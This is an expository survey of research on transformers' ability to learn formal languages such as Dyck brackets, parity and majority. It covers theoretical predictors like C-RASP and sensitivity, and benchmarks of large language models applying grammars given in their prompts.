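Position encodings made generalisation worse. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, found the same for strings of a's, b's, c's and d's with as many a's as d's and as many b's as c's, such as `aabcdd`. The table gives the percentage of strings predicted correctly at every position:

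| Language | Position encodings | Training range | Up to twice the range | Up to three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | absolute | 100 | 91 | 51 |
| Boolean expressions | none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nested a's, b's, c's and d's | sine and cosine | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Nested a's, b's, c's and d's | none | 100 | 98 | 23 |

Position encodings probably hurt because longer strings contain positions that were absent from training. Without encodings, a causal mask still provides some information about order, since each token can attend to one more token than the previous one could. Even without encodings, though, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld's transformers got only 23% of the longest strings right, while their LSTMs got all of them right.

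Removing positional encodings can also make a task impossible. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested strings with one type of bracket nested at most two deep. Transformers with encodings got 75% of strings right at the training lengths but 3% on longer strings. Transformers without encodings got only 8% right even at the training lengths. Without encodings, attention averages identical vectors after `(`, `((` or `(((`, so the result is the same each time and the network can't detect when it has reached the depth limit. A special token at the start would remove this obstacle, because its share of the average would fall from a half to a third to a quarter.

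### How the task changes the result

These experiments may make Dyck-1 look easier to recognise than it is, because they used only valid strings. To predict the next symbol of a valid string, a network only needs to determine whether any bracket is still open. A recogniser also needs the second round of counting, which checks for surplus closing brackets at earlier positions.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, used a third kind of task, in which the network reads one string, such as `011`, and writes another, such as `110`. They chose this partly because there is no general way to pick a finite set of invalid strings that is sufficient for training a recogniser. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and measured the share of output symbols that were correct on strings longer than those in training.

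*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* found that transformers and simple RNNs failed to generalise on non-regular tasks, while LSTMs could also handle tasks that require counting. Only networks with a built-in stack or tape generalised on the context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Some networks fitted the training data perfectly but still failed to generalise, even with more data.

Reversing a string requires remembering the order of its symbols, which a count doesn't record, so this result need not contradict the success on Dyck-1. The experiments also treated positions differently. Delétang and colleagues tried four kinds of position encoding and none at all, but their transformers had no causal mask, so those without encodings had no information about order. Their experiments therefore didn't test the combination that had worked for counting, a causal mask without position encodings.

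Writing the reversed string also allows fewer shortcuts than recognising it. A network that has learned only the output's length must still guess each bit, whereas in Butoi and colleagues' recognition task it can reach 95% accuracy by checking just the marker and the length. This may be why the two studies rank the architectures differently on reversal. It may also be why Butoi and colleagues usually saw no sharp decline on longer strings, since a format check works equally well at any length.

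The studies also disagree about how well transformers recognise strings whose first and last symbols match. Delétang and colleagues found that transformers struggled with this task and recurrent networks did well, whereas Butoi and colleagues found the opposite. Neither study isolated the cause, but the results may differ because the studies read the network's answer from different places. Butoi and colleagues read it from the last symbol's vector, so attention only has to find the first symbol, while Delétang and colleagues read it from a blank token after the input, so attention has to find both.

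### Easy and hard invalid strings

Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld also trained networks to recognise mirror strings. The first half of each string had 1 to 11 symbols in training and 12 or 13 in the generalisation tests. The transformer's accuracy fell from 99.5% at the training lengths to 50.4% when each half had 12 symbols, while the LSTM's fell only from 97.8% to 96.0%.

That LSTM did much better than Butoi and colleagues' best one, which scored 88%, but Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld's invalid strings were all random. A network that compares only the four outermost pairs of symbols rejects 15 out of 16 random strings, which is enough for about 97% accuracy. It would miss most of Butoi and colleagues' edited strings, where the only mismatch may be anywhere among hundreds of symbols. The LSTM's high score is therefore weak evidence that it remembered the whole first half.

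The transformer's failure is harder to attribute to the invalid strings, since it did no better than guessing even on easy ones. In valid strings of the lengths used in training, one attention head gave its highest weight to the mirrored position 95% of the time. But that position depends on the string's length. The first symbol's partner is at position 22 in the longest training strings and at position 24 in the next test, and the network had not been trained on position 24.

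Transformers also show weaknesses on regular languages when tested on edited strings. On Butoi and colleagues' Dyck strings with two bracket types and at most three levels of nesting, the transformer had the most trouble rejecting strings one or two edits away from a valid one, even though it had trained on many such strings.

### Does failure mean inability?

Simple solutions exist for several of the languages that transformers failed to learn. Counting is enough for Dyck-1, and for the nested a's, b's, c's and d's if the network also checks their order. For Marked Reversal, suppose the marker is at position m. A symbol at a later position i should match the one at position 2m − i. Attention can find that position by giving each position j the score

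`2j(2m − i) − j²`,

which is highest when j = 2m − i. In `011#110`, m is 4, so the symbol at position 5 looks at position 3. The network then only has to check for mismatches, a single marker and equal lengths. This works with hard attention and position encodings that contain j and j², which differ from the ones Butoi and colleagues used. A similar search by stack height would probably solve Stack Manipulation.

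Unmarked Reversal is less clear. A transformer with causal masking can't locate the midpoint at any position before the last symbol, so this method doesn't work directly. It would work if blank tokens followed the input and the transformer compared one pair of symbols at each. The mask may therefore cause part of the failure on this language, although Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld's transformers could attend in both directions and still failed.

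Other failures disappeared after a small change to the network or another training run:

- **Another layer.** Bhattamishra and colleagues tested a version of Dyck-1 in which a special symbol cancels everything before it. On strings longer than those in training, one-layer transformers scored 39% and two-layer ones 99%. They proved that a single layer without position encodings can't solve this task.
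- **Another encoding.** To recognise strings of a's with an even length, Bhattamishra and colleagues used an encoding that alternates between two values. Accuracy at the training lengths rose from 1% to 100%, and longer strings were no problem either. The same encoding scored 0% when the length had to be a multiple of four.
- **Another random start.** In one set of ten runs on parity, Butoi and colleagues' simple RNNs averaged 57%, but the best run was perfect. The average and spread suggest that the other nine did little better than guessing.

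The failure on mirror strings has been more persistent. Butoi and colleagues found it even in their larger networks, and Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld found it with a different mask and different invalid strings. Longer training strings don't always prevent failure either. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested 50 regular languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols. On some languages, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on strings of up to 500 symbols, but on others it usually fell soon after strings exceeded the training lengths.

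### What a convincing negative result would need

A stronger test would compare each score with the score that simple shortcuts achieve, and report accuracy separately for valid, random and slightly edited strings. On Marked Reversal, a model can score 95% overall without comparing the two halves at all.

Attributing a failure to transformers themselves would also require evidence that the training strings contain enough information to learn the language. Delétang and colleagues have this evidence for some tasks, because their stack networks generalised where transformers didn't. Butoi and colleagues have no comparable success on the reversal languages, so their results don't show whether transformers failed because of their own weakness or because there were too few suitable examples.

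Researchers could distinguish a failure of training from a limit on what the network can compute by putting hand-built weights into the same architecture and testing it at the same input lengths and numerical precision. If the network then recognises the language, training has failed to find a solution that exists. Otherwise, the construction may depend on an encoding or a level of precision that the trained network lacks.

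The test should also vary the encodings, the mask, the number of layers and the training lengths, with many runs for each combination. If ten runs all fail, the success rate per run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If 40 runs all fail, it could still be as high as 7%. More failed runs would lower this limit, but only a proof can show that no suitable weights exist.

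## Can large language models apply a grammar given in the prompt?

The networks in the previous section each learned one language from examples. A large language model can instead receive a grammar in its prompt and apply rules it has probably never seen. In tests published up to April 2026, the best models did well with small grammars and short strings, but their accuracy fell quickly as the grammars or strings grew. Applying an arbitrary grammar is also harder in theory than recognising one fixed language.

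### When the grammar is part of the input

A fixed grammar has a constant number of rules, which a designer can build into the transformer's weights. A grammar given as part of the input can be as large as the input allows. *Recognizing Shuffled Languages* calls this second case the uniform version of the membership problem. Every fixed context-free language is in LogCFL, but the uniform problem is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in P.

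The problem is this hard even when the string is empty, because grammar rules can encode chains of implications. Suppose a car's battery is charged (B) and its key is turned (K). If both are true, the motor runs (M), and if the motor runs, the car moves (C). As a grammar with C as the start symbol, this becomes:

- `B → ε`, `K → ε`
- `M → BK`
- `C → M`

The derivation `C ⇒ M ⇒ BK ⇒ K ⇒ ε` shows that the car moves. Without the rule `K → ε`, the symbol K could never disappear, so the grammar would not generate the empty string.

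Rules like these can describe any Boolean circuit. An AND gate becomes one rule with both inputs on the right-hand side, and an OR gate becomes one rule per input. To handle NOT gates, each gate gets a second symbol that can generate the empty string exactly when the gate outputs 0. The grammar then generates the empty string exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Evaluating circuits is P-complete, so the grammar problem is at least as hard as any problem in P.

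An ordinary program can still solve it quickly by marking the symbols that can disappear, rewriting the grammar without empty rules and running CYK. According to University of Scranton notes on parsing, there is always a rewritten grammar that generates the same strings, apart from the empty string. But finding the symbols that can disappear is itself P-complete, so the rewriting doesn't avoid the difficulty.

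Merrill and Sabharwal concluded that no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can solve the problem for all grammars with empty rules, unless L equals P. Their conclusion holds as long as TC0 differs from P, which is a weaker assumption than any behind the limits for a single language.

Looping probably doesn't help enough either. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, explain that nobody has found a highly parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem. Jerad and colleagues needed only about log N loops because the parse tree for N tokens is small. Empty rules can make the tree enormous. For example, the rules `A₁ → A₂A₂`, `A₂ → A₃A₃` and so on to `A₅₀ → A₅₁A₅₁`, plus `A₅₁ → ε`, give the empty string a tree with over two quadrillion nodes. Halving it repeatedly would take about 51 rounds, as many as there are rules. A chain of thought can instead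 mark the symbols one after another, and a polynomially long chain is enough for every problem in P.

### Judging strings

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 200 random grammars. For each grammar, their program creates fewer than 500 terminals and fewer than 500 non-terminals. It then draws fewer than 500 random rules like `NT5 → NT0 NT5` and fewer than 500 like `NT0 → t30`, and removes useless ones. They aimed for ten valid and ten invalid strings of every length from 1 to 50 for each grammar. They produced the valid strings by applying rules at random, and the invalid ones by choosing random tokens and discarding any string the grammar could generate.

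None of these grammars has empty rules, so P-completeness doesn't explain why the test is hard. According to *RELIC*, the problem without empty rules is at least as hard as any problem in NC1, but can be solved by circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates take any number of inputs.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most accurate, at 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano scored about 54%, and three small open models did no better than guessing. Some models did well on small grammars, but all were at or below chance as the number of rules with two non-terminals on the right approached 500. Accuracy also dropped sharply as strings got longer, with the turning point between 5 and 15 tokens, depending on the model. On 50-token strings, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini almost always answered that the string was valid.

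The models would probably have scored even lower if the invalid strings had been slightly edited versions of valid ones. Petty, Hu and colleagues built a way to generate such strings but didn't use it, because the models already did poorly on random strings.

### Less reasoning on longer strings

The models often used a correct method. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, found a full derivation of a five-token string by applying the rule `NT5 → NT0 NT5` three times. In other cases, a model abandoned the rules for an irrelevant shortcut. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 rejected one string because it didn't contain the token `t27`, which wasn't in the grammar. The answer still counted as correct because the string was invalid.

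To measure how often this happens, Petty, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the visible reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. A response counted as rule-based only if it gave a full derivation or showed rigorously that none exists. The share of such responses peaked at very short lengths, then fell quickly as the models switched to guessing. GPT-5's classifications matched human annotators' on 83% of 62 sampled responses.

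The models' token use also did not keep up with the extra work that longer strings should require. For a 50-token string and 500 rules with two non-terminals on the right, CYK makes about 20,800 cuts and up to ten million rule checks. A model can skip most of these checks because few symbols fit any given piece of the string. But the researchers estimate that a string ten times as long should still need at least 50 times as many steps. Token use rose more slowly than string length, peaked at around 10% of the models' limits and then declined.

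OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed the same pattern. Petty, Hu and colleagues infer that these models also start guessing, and call this "quiet quitting". The inference is plausible but not certain, because a short response can also correctly prove that a string is invalid, for instance if no rule allows its last token to end a string.

Training on correct answers didn't help the two small Gemma models the researchers tested, and they suggest training on full derivations instead. *Reasoning Core* (2025) offers suitable problems for reinforcement learning, including writing out a string's parse tree, which a program can check. In a test from *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (2026), models must write out a whole CYK table, so a program can also check every intermediate result.

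### Writing programs and translations

In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) tested newer models on judging and writing strings. Each prompt contained the grammar of a small programming language for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up objects. To keep models from relying on familiar keywords, the researchers replaced words like "loop" with meaningless ones like `v_xkqm`. Loops and conditions could be nested up to ten levels deep.

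There were three tasks. In the first, the model judged whether a program followed the grammar. In the second, it wrote a program that would bring the robot to a given final state. In the third, it translated detailed instructions into a program. Each task had 200 test cases, and the prompts told the models to reason step by step. The table shows the success rates of six of the ten models, in per cent:

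| Model | Judging | Reaching a state: valid / correct result | Following instructions: valid / correct result / same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92 | 96 / 76.5 | 40 / 34.5 / 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86 | 100 / 96.5 | 68.5 / 60 / 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 100 / 90 | 65 / 60.5 / 6 |
| Mimo-V2-flash | 79.5 | 69.5 / 54 | 21.5 / 17.5 / 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 95.5 / 60 | 38 / 16 / 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

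The best scores for judging are much higher than in *RELIC*, but the grammars are much easier. They have few rules, and explicit markers show where each block begins and ends, so a parser rarely has to try different ways to divide a string.

The second task is easier than the third because the model can choose a simple program. In one example, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north and has to end at (0, 46) facing west, so it only needs to move 46 steps and turn left. A score of 100% for valid programs on the second task therefore doesn't show that a model can handle deep nesting. The instructions in the third task prescribe the nesting, and the best model wrote a valid program only 68.5% of the time.

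The last number in the table requires the program's structure to match the instructions exactly. A model that simplifies "(4 times 0) plus 4" to 4 fails this test even though the robot behaves correctly. Li and colleagues report that this error was common, which may explain why GPT-5-mini's score fell from 60.5% to 6%.

Li and colleagues varied the nesting limit for Mimo-V2-flash to study the effect of depth. The model wrote valid programs 42% of the time with a limit of two levels but only 10% with a limit of 20. Programs written under a higher limit also tend to be longer, so depth may not be the only cause. They also conclude that models rely on familiar keywords, but their evidence is weak. The share of valid programs rose from 21.5% to 24.5% with ordinary keywords, a difference of six programs out of 200, which could easily be chance.

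*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) tested translation between invented languages. In a synchronous grammar, each rule has two right-hand sides, one for each language. For example, `VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩` puts the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second. The model received the whole grammar and a sentence, and its translation had to match the correct one exactly.

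GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from 25 rules towards 10,000, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference. GPT-5 most often erred by choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving words untranslated or omitting words. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the right rules in a long list rather than in rearranging phrases. Unfamiliar script also mattered, since no model translated any sentence correctly into Hebrew script with vowel marks, although the underlying grammars were of the same kind.

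All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better.

### One pass, a chain of thought or a parser

The fixed-depth limits concern models that answer yes or no in a single pass. They also apply to each token of a program that a model writes without reasoning first, although the model can read what it has already written. Li and colleagues found that Mimo-V2-flash, with a nesting limit of two levels, wrote valid programs 9.5% of the time when answering directly and 42% of the time with a chain of thought. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because the limits don't establish the length or depth at which a particular model must fail.

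These limits don't apply to a model that reasons at length, so they don't explain why o3 failed on *RELIC*. A long enough chain of thought could carry out CYK, but the model has to follow the method without mistakes and not stop before it is finished.

In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) likewise blame inefficiency rather than an absolute limit, because extra computation kept improving the results. Their 115 tasks include 44 on context-free languages, and an answer counts only if all its parts are correct. On the languages that a stack machine can recognise without guessing, o3 answered 21% of the tasks correctly and took 26 seconds on average, while an ordinary program took less than a thousandth of a second. The low accuracy may partly reflect unclear questions. In the example task they print,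 which concerns a more powerful kind of machine, the rules give two different moves for the same situation, so they don't determine a unique answer.

A model that can run code can pass the grammar and the string to a parser. *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers* (2026) measures the running times of such parsers in milliseconds. The fixed-depth limits don't apply to the combined system, because the parser can take as many steps as it needs. The model only has to copy the input correctly and call the parser, so a correct answer doesn't show that the transformer itself can parse.

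Software can also enforce a grammar while a model writes. At each step, a program checks which candidate tokens could still lead to a valid string and blocks the rest (*TruncProof*, 2026). *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) adapts this to diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. On a test with a notation for chemical molecules, it raised one model's share of valid outputs from 66.0% to 98.7%. But the check only covers syntax. In Li and colleagues' test, about one in eight of the valid programs that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote from instructions still made the robot do the wrong thing.

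## Do limits on expressivity predict what a transformer will learn?

Membership in TC0 is a poor predictor of whether a transformer will learn a language, because transformers learn some TC0 languages easily and fail on others. A much better predictor is the narrower test of whether a short program in a transformer-like language such as C-RASP solves the task at every length. But this test gives little indication of how many training examples a transformer needs or how long they must be, and its predictions for bracket languages have been mixed.

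### Why TC0 is a poor guide

Parity and Majority are both in TC0, and Majority needs only a single threshold gate. Butoi and colleagues' transformers learned Majority almost perfectly, but on Parity the best of 40 did little better than guessing. Knowing that a language is in TC0 therefore doesn't tell us whether a transformer will learn it.

Smaller standard complexity classes don't predict what a transformer will learn. AC0 excludes Majority, which transformers learn, but includes the language of strings of a's, b's and e's whose last symbol other than e is b. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* reports that transformers failed to generalise to longer strings of this language, although a two-state automaton recognises it. The transformer has to find the last a or b, which many e's may follow, and attention has difficulty giving that symbol more weight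 than all the earlier ones. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* concludes that none of the established complexity classes predicts how well transformers handle longer strings.

### Tasks with short programs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a test designed for transformers. They conjectured that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

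- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short program in RASP-L, a small language in which each line compiles into at most one layer.
- The training data are so varied that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L programs store numbers in eight bits. They can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. A transformer that has learned to halve positions in strings of 20 tokens has no obvious way to extend this to strings of 50.

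Zhou and colleagues wrote short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. They found no short programs for adding decimal numbers, for Parity or for copying strings with repeats. Trained transformers generalised well on the four tasks with programs and poorly on the other three. On Parity they did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

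The researchers then changed the format of some tasks to make the programs shorter or longer. Parity had a short program when the transformer labelled each position and wrote down the running parity. In this format, most runs trained on more than 35 bits were perfect on 50 bits. For the most-common-symbol task, the researchers added intermediate steps that were harder to compute than the answer, and the results got worse. This is stronger evidence for the conjecture than a match with known results, because the conjecture correctly predicted the effect of each change.

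RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so researchers can't prove that a task has no short program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* therefore uses C-RASP, the language of counting and comparing, with two optional additions. Programs may use position information that repeats periodically, and they may look a fixed distance back. The paper proves a guarantee for an idealised learner, which works as follows:

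1. For each n, it considers transformers that can read up to n tokens.
2. It keeps those that give the correct output on every string of up to n/2 tokens.
3. From these it picks one with nearly the lowest penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions.

If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some threshold, the chosen transformer is correct on all strings of up to n tokens, where n is twice the training length. The penalty stays below a fixed limit, and the transformers below that limit implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each incorrect algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training strings are long enough to expose a mistake in each, only correct algorithms remain.

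Real training differs considerably from this learner. There are about 2.3 quadrillion bit strings of up to 50 symbols, so no training set contains them all. The guarantee is also weaker for tasks that have no program of this kind. Fitting ever longer strings then requires ever more layers, heads or precision, or ever larger weights, which makes generalisation unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The theory predicted the results well in experiments on eight algorithmic tasks and the 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues had collected. The researchers found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on those 13 languages and failed to do so on the other four. However, the researchers chose the training settings partly by testing on strings of up to 100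 symbols, so the results show what training can achieve under favourable conditions.

The theory also explains why position encodings matter for some languages. To recognise even-length strings of a's, a C-RASP program needs periodic position information. This fits Bhattamishra and colleagues' success with an encoding that alternates between two values. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the same theory to explain why transformers keep making occasional errors on a task that requires remembering a single bit. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, that gives similar guarantees when both vocabulary and length grow.

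### Predicting the number of layers

C-RASP can also predict how many layers a transformer needs. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* tests this on strings made of a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's. The string `aabbba`, for example, has three blocks. At each position the transformer has to predict which symbols could come next, including the end of the string, so it must detect when it has reached the last block.

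With three blocks, a position is in the last block if it holds an *a* and there is a *b* before it. Checking this takes one level of counting. With four blocks, the position must hold a *b* and come after an *a* that follows another *b*, so one count depends on another. In general, k blocks take k − 2 levels of nested counting, and the paper proves that no program with fewer levels works. Each level of counting corresponds to one transformer layer.

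The researchers trained transformers without position encodings on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of strings on which every prediction was correct:

| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | One layer too few | Predicted number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 51 | 100 |
| 6 | 4 | 37 | 100 |
| 7 | 5 | 49 | 100 |
| 8 | 6 | 75 | 95 |
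| 9 | 7 | 66 | 95 |
| 10 | 8 | 77 | 96 |
| 11 | 9 | 31 | 96 |
| 12 | 10 | 27 | 62 |

Accuracy gets close to 100% once a transformer has the predicted number of layers, except for 12 blocks. But a transformer with one layer too few still got as many as 77% of strings right. The theorem only shows that such a transformer must fail on some strings, and we can't use it to predict how many of them a test will contain.

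### No general limit on the training length

The idealised learner succeeds once the training strings are long enough, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the program's size, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

The proof uses the ability of a C-RASP program to check whether the numbers of different letters in a string solve an equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049. A program that accepts only strings encoding a solution therefore rejects every string of up to a billion symbols, and no training set of such strings can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.

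Other equations may have far larger solutions or none. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a whole-number solution. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient training length, we could decide this by checking every string up to that length, so no algorithm can calculate one.

This is a worst-case result, and simple programs need much shorter training strings. For Majority and other languages with one level of counting, training on strings whose length is polynomial in the largest constant in the program is enough. Still, someone who finds a C-RASP program for a new task has no general way to tell whether strings of 50 or 50 million symbols will be enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation so far, but says the lack of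 a general bound leads to "strange paradoxes".

### Why Parity is harder to learn than Majority

C-RASP predicts that transformers fail on Parity but doesn't explain what goes wrong during training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation based on sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of bits in a random string, on average, that would each change the answer if flipped.

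For Parity, every bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. For Majority, a bit matters only if the others are evenly split. With three bits, no single flip changes the majority in `000` or `111`, but in each of the other six strings two of the three flips do. The average is therefore 12/8 = 1.5, compared with 3 for Parity. The difference grows with the length:

| Bits | Parity | Majority | Majority as a share of the length |
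|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 101 | 101 | 8.0 | 8% |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 25.3 | 2.5% |

Attention usually gives each bit of an n-bit input an influence of about 1/n, so a transformer that computes a sensitive function must magnify tiny differences, typically through layer normalisation. For example, Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer for Parity depends on the sign of a tiny difference, and a small error in a weight can reverse that sign. The good weights therefore lie in a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply in almost every direction.

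Hahn and Rofin proved that this is unavoidable. Suppose a transformer answers +1 or −1, and we move its weights a small distance in a random direction. For long strings, the average squared change in the output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the string length n, if the transformer is much wider than it is deep. For Parity this ratio is always 1, which is the change we would see if the altered transformer always output 0, halfway between the two answers. For Majority the ratio approaches 0, so the theorem implies no such problem.

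The result also explains why transformers trained on Parity don't generalise to longer strings. Even if training gets extremely close to perfect weights, the remaining error makes the answers wrong once the strings are long enough.

In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the loss minimum for Parity became sharper as the length increased from 4 to 30 bits. The minimum for Majority was orders of magnitude less sharp and hardly changed with length. When transformers learned Parity on 25 bits, the sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped. When they wrote down the running parity, the minimum stayed flat even at around 300 bits.

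Another experiment trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using between 128 and 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Their answers on the remaining strings made the learned function less sensitive than the true one. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) develops this idea, arguing that functions which combine many bits need larger weights and lead to a more strongly curved loss.

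The theorem describes the minima but not how training moves towards them, and it covers only transformers without causal masking. Average sensitivity is also a poor measure of difficulty for most grammars. Among random strings of 100 round brackets, only about one in 640 is balanced. Flipping any bracket in a balanced string unbalances it, yet the average sensitivity is only 0.3. It is low because nearly all random strings are unbalanced and usually stay so when one bracket is flipped, not because balanced strings are easy to recognise.

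### How many examples a short program needs

A short program can also give an upper bound on the number of examples a learner needs. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) derive one in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* for Guess and Check, a learner that repeatedly draws all of a transformer's weights at random until the transformer fits every training string.

Suppose a small transformer, called the teacher, recognises the language. A larger one, the student, contains a copy of the teacher if M of its weights have particular values. These include the teacher's own weights and those that would otherwise let the rest of the student interfere. All other weights are free. If each weight has Q possible values, a random draw produces such a copy with probability at least 1/Q^M. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then has an error below ε if it sees

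`N ≥ (M·ln Q + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε`

examples. This resembles the earlier bound for a finite list of candidates, but M takes the place of the total number of weights. For a given program, M grows in proportion to the student's width, while the total number of weights grows with the square of the width.

The paper's example is Dyck-1. If the teacher has 20 numbers per token and the student has 12 layers, 256 numbers per token and 16-bit weights, the formula gives M ≈ 237,000, so about 260 million strings are enough for 1% error at 99% confidence. Doubling the student's width roughly doubles the number of strings. The bound is probably far too high, partly because the calculation uses a teacher with seven layers, one for each operation in the program, although two are enough.

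Nobody could run Guess and Check on a real transformer, because finding a copy of the teacher by chance would take an astronomical number of draws. Researchers study it because gradient descent may also tend to find solutions that occupy a large share of the possible weights. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test their bound in experiments. It also applies only to test strings from the same source as the training strings, so it can't predict performance on longer strings.

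*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related limit without restricting weights to Q values. If the weights stay within fixed bounds and every answer must be clear by a fixed margin, small changes to the weights can't produce a different function. The weights can therefore encode only a limited number of functions, and this limit doesn't grow with input length.

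*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) extended the Guess and Check bound to longer strings, for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision. A finite-state device can track whether the student and teacher have disagreed on a string so far, and it never returns to a state it has left. If its longest path has C steps, the student and teacher may agree on all training strings of fewer than C symbols but disagree on a longer string.

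With two symbols and C = 10, a random string of 10 symbols may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the path. For a string of 20 symbols, the chance is at least 59%. Doubling the length can therefore reduce the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. This suggests that when training tokens are limited, it is often better to use fewer but longer strings.

Henry and colleagues tested these predictions with ordinary gradient-based training on three families of simple tasks. Tasks that need a larger teacher required more and longer training strings, while the student's size made little difference. But the constants in the bounds are too large to give realistic numbers yet. The theory also leaves out most grammars. A device that never returns to a state can't recognise Parity. It also can't recognise Majority or unlimited nesting, because those languages aren't regular.

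### The forecasts side by side

The table compares the forecasts for five languages. The accuracies are for recognising strings much longer than most training strings, where guessing gives about 50%. The figures for Majority and Parity are Butoi and colleagues' best, and the others are the best that Jerad and colleagues obtained with fixed depth.

| Language | In TC0? | C-RASP program? | Sensitivity | Sample bound from a program? | Observed accuracy |
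|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Yes | Yes, should generalise | Low, no obstacle | Yes | Nearly 100% |
| Parity | Yes | No, should fail | High, sharp minimum | No result | 60% |
| Dyck-1 | Yes | Yes, should generalise | Low, but uninformative | Yes | 85% |
| Dyck-2 | Yes | No, should fail | No result | No result | 83% |
| True formulas | Only if TC0 = NC1 | No, should fail | No result | No result | 80% |

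"No result" doesn't mean that the language needs many examples, since even a hidden parity can be identified from few.

C-RASP can't express true formulas for the same reason it can't express Dyck-2. The opening `(1 and ` needs only a closing bracket after its second operand, while a plain `(` that starts with another formula needs something like ` and 1)`. The two openings therefore work like two types of bracket, and a program has to track their order. This argument doesn't depend on whether TC0 differs from NC1, but it assumes that the program must reject badly formed strings. Jerad and colleagues' invalid formulas were all well formed but false.

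For Majority and Parity, both C-RASP and sensitivity match the results. For brackets, the match depends on the experiment. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers predicted the next symbols of Dyck-1 perfectly on strings up to three times as long as those in training, as C-RASP suggests. But in Jerad and colleagues' recognition test, transformers did almost equally well on Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, even though only Dyck-1 has a C-RASP program.

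One possible reason is that counting each type of bracket separately is enough to reject most invalid strings. Random strings and random edits seldom produce crossed brackets like `({)}`, which counting can't detect. A test with many crossed brackets would show more clearly whether the transformers had learned Dyck-2 or only how to count. Counting still wouldn't explain why they scored only 85% on Dyck-1.

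### Hard strings can be rare

A proof that a transformer can't recognise a language shows only that it gets at least one string wrong. Training loss and test accuracy are averages, so they can look excellent if the difficult strings are rare or very long.

For example, no C-RASP program recognises all of Dyck-2, but one can correctly classify strings nested at most nine levels deep and reject anything deeper. If the bracket grammar opens another pair with probability 1/4, this program wrongly rejects only about one valid string in 88,600. Adding invalid strings to the test can make the score even less informative. A model that rejects everything is right on 99.8% of random strings of 100 round brackets.

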